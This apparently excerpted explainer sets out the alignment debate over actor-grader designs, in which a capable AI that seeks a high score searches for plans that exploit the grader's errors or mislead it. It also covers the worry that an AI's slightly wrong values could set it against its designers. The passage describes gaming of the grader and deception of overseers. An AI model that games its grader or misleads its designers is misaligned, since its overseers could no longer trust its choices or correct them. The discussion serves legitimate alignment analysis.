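Some alignment researchers agree that an exact maximizer of a flawed objective would be dangerous but deny that an advanced AI has to be one. They attribute the danger to a design in which an *actor* proposes plans, a *grader* scores them, and the actor's only aim is a high score. Every realistic grader makes mistakes, so some bad plans receive high scores. A more capable actor searches more plans and is more likely to find these bad ones.

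Searching more plans can raise the top score without improving the chosen plan. Suppose all plans are equally good and the grader's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest-scoring plan is overrated by 1.5 in a search of 10 plans, 3.2 in a search of 1,000, and 4.9 in a search of a million.

The critics compare a child who wants to work hard and behave well with one who wants their mother to judge that they do. The two act alike at first, but as the second child becomes cleverer, it finds ways to earn her approval that have nothing to do with work or behaviour. The critics conclude that designers should try to create an AI that values the intended goal itself, and they do not object to using a grader to train it. The distinction also applies to the racing drones. A reward shaped their networks during training, but in flight the networks turn observations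 into motor commands and do not search for ways to increase a score.

Other researchers reply that giving an AI the right values is as hard as building the right grader. They argue that if training instils a slightly wrong value, a capable AI will pursue that instead. The critics answer that errors in an AI's values have different effects from errors in a grader. For example, an AI that values diamonds has a reason to avoid plans that would trick it into seeing diamonds that aren't there, while an actor that wants a high score from a grader has a reason to look for plans that trick the grader.

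This answer protects the AI from what it would consider mistakes, but not necessarily from what its designers would consider mistakes. The designers may regard a plan as exploiting a loophole, while the AI regards it as a clever way to get what it values. The conflict between actor and grader would then reappear between the AI and its designers.

Defenders of graders also suggest making the grader more capable as the actor improves, since judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one. Critics doubt that judging is still easier when the actor knows how the grader works and designs plans to mislead it.
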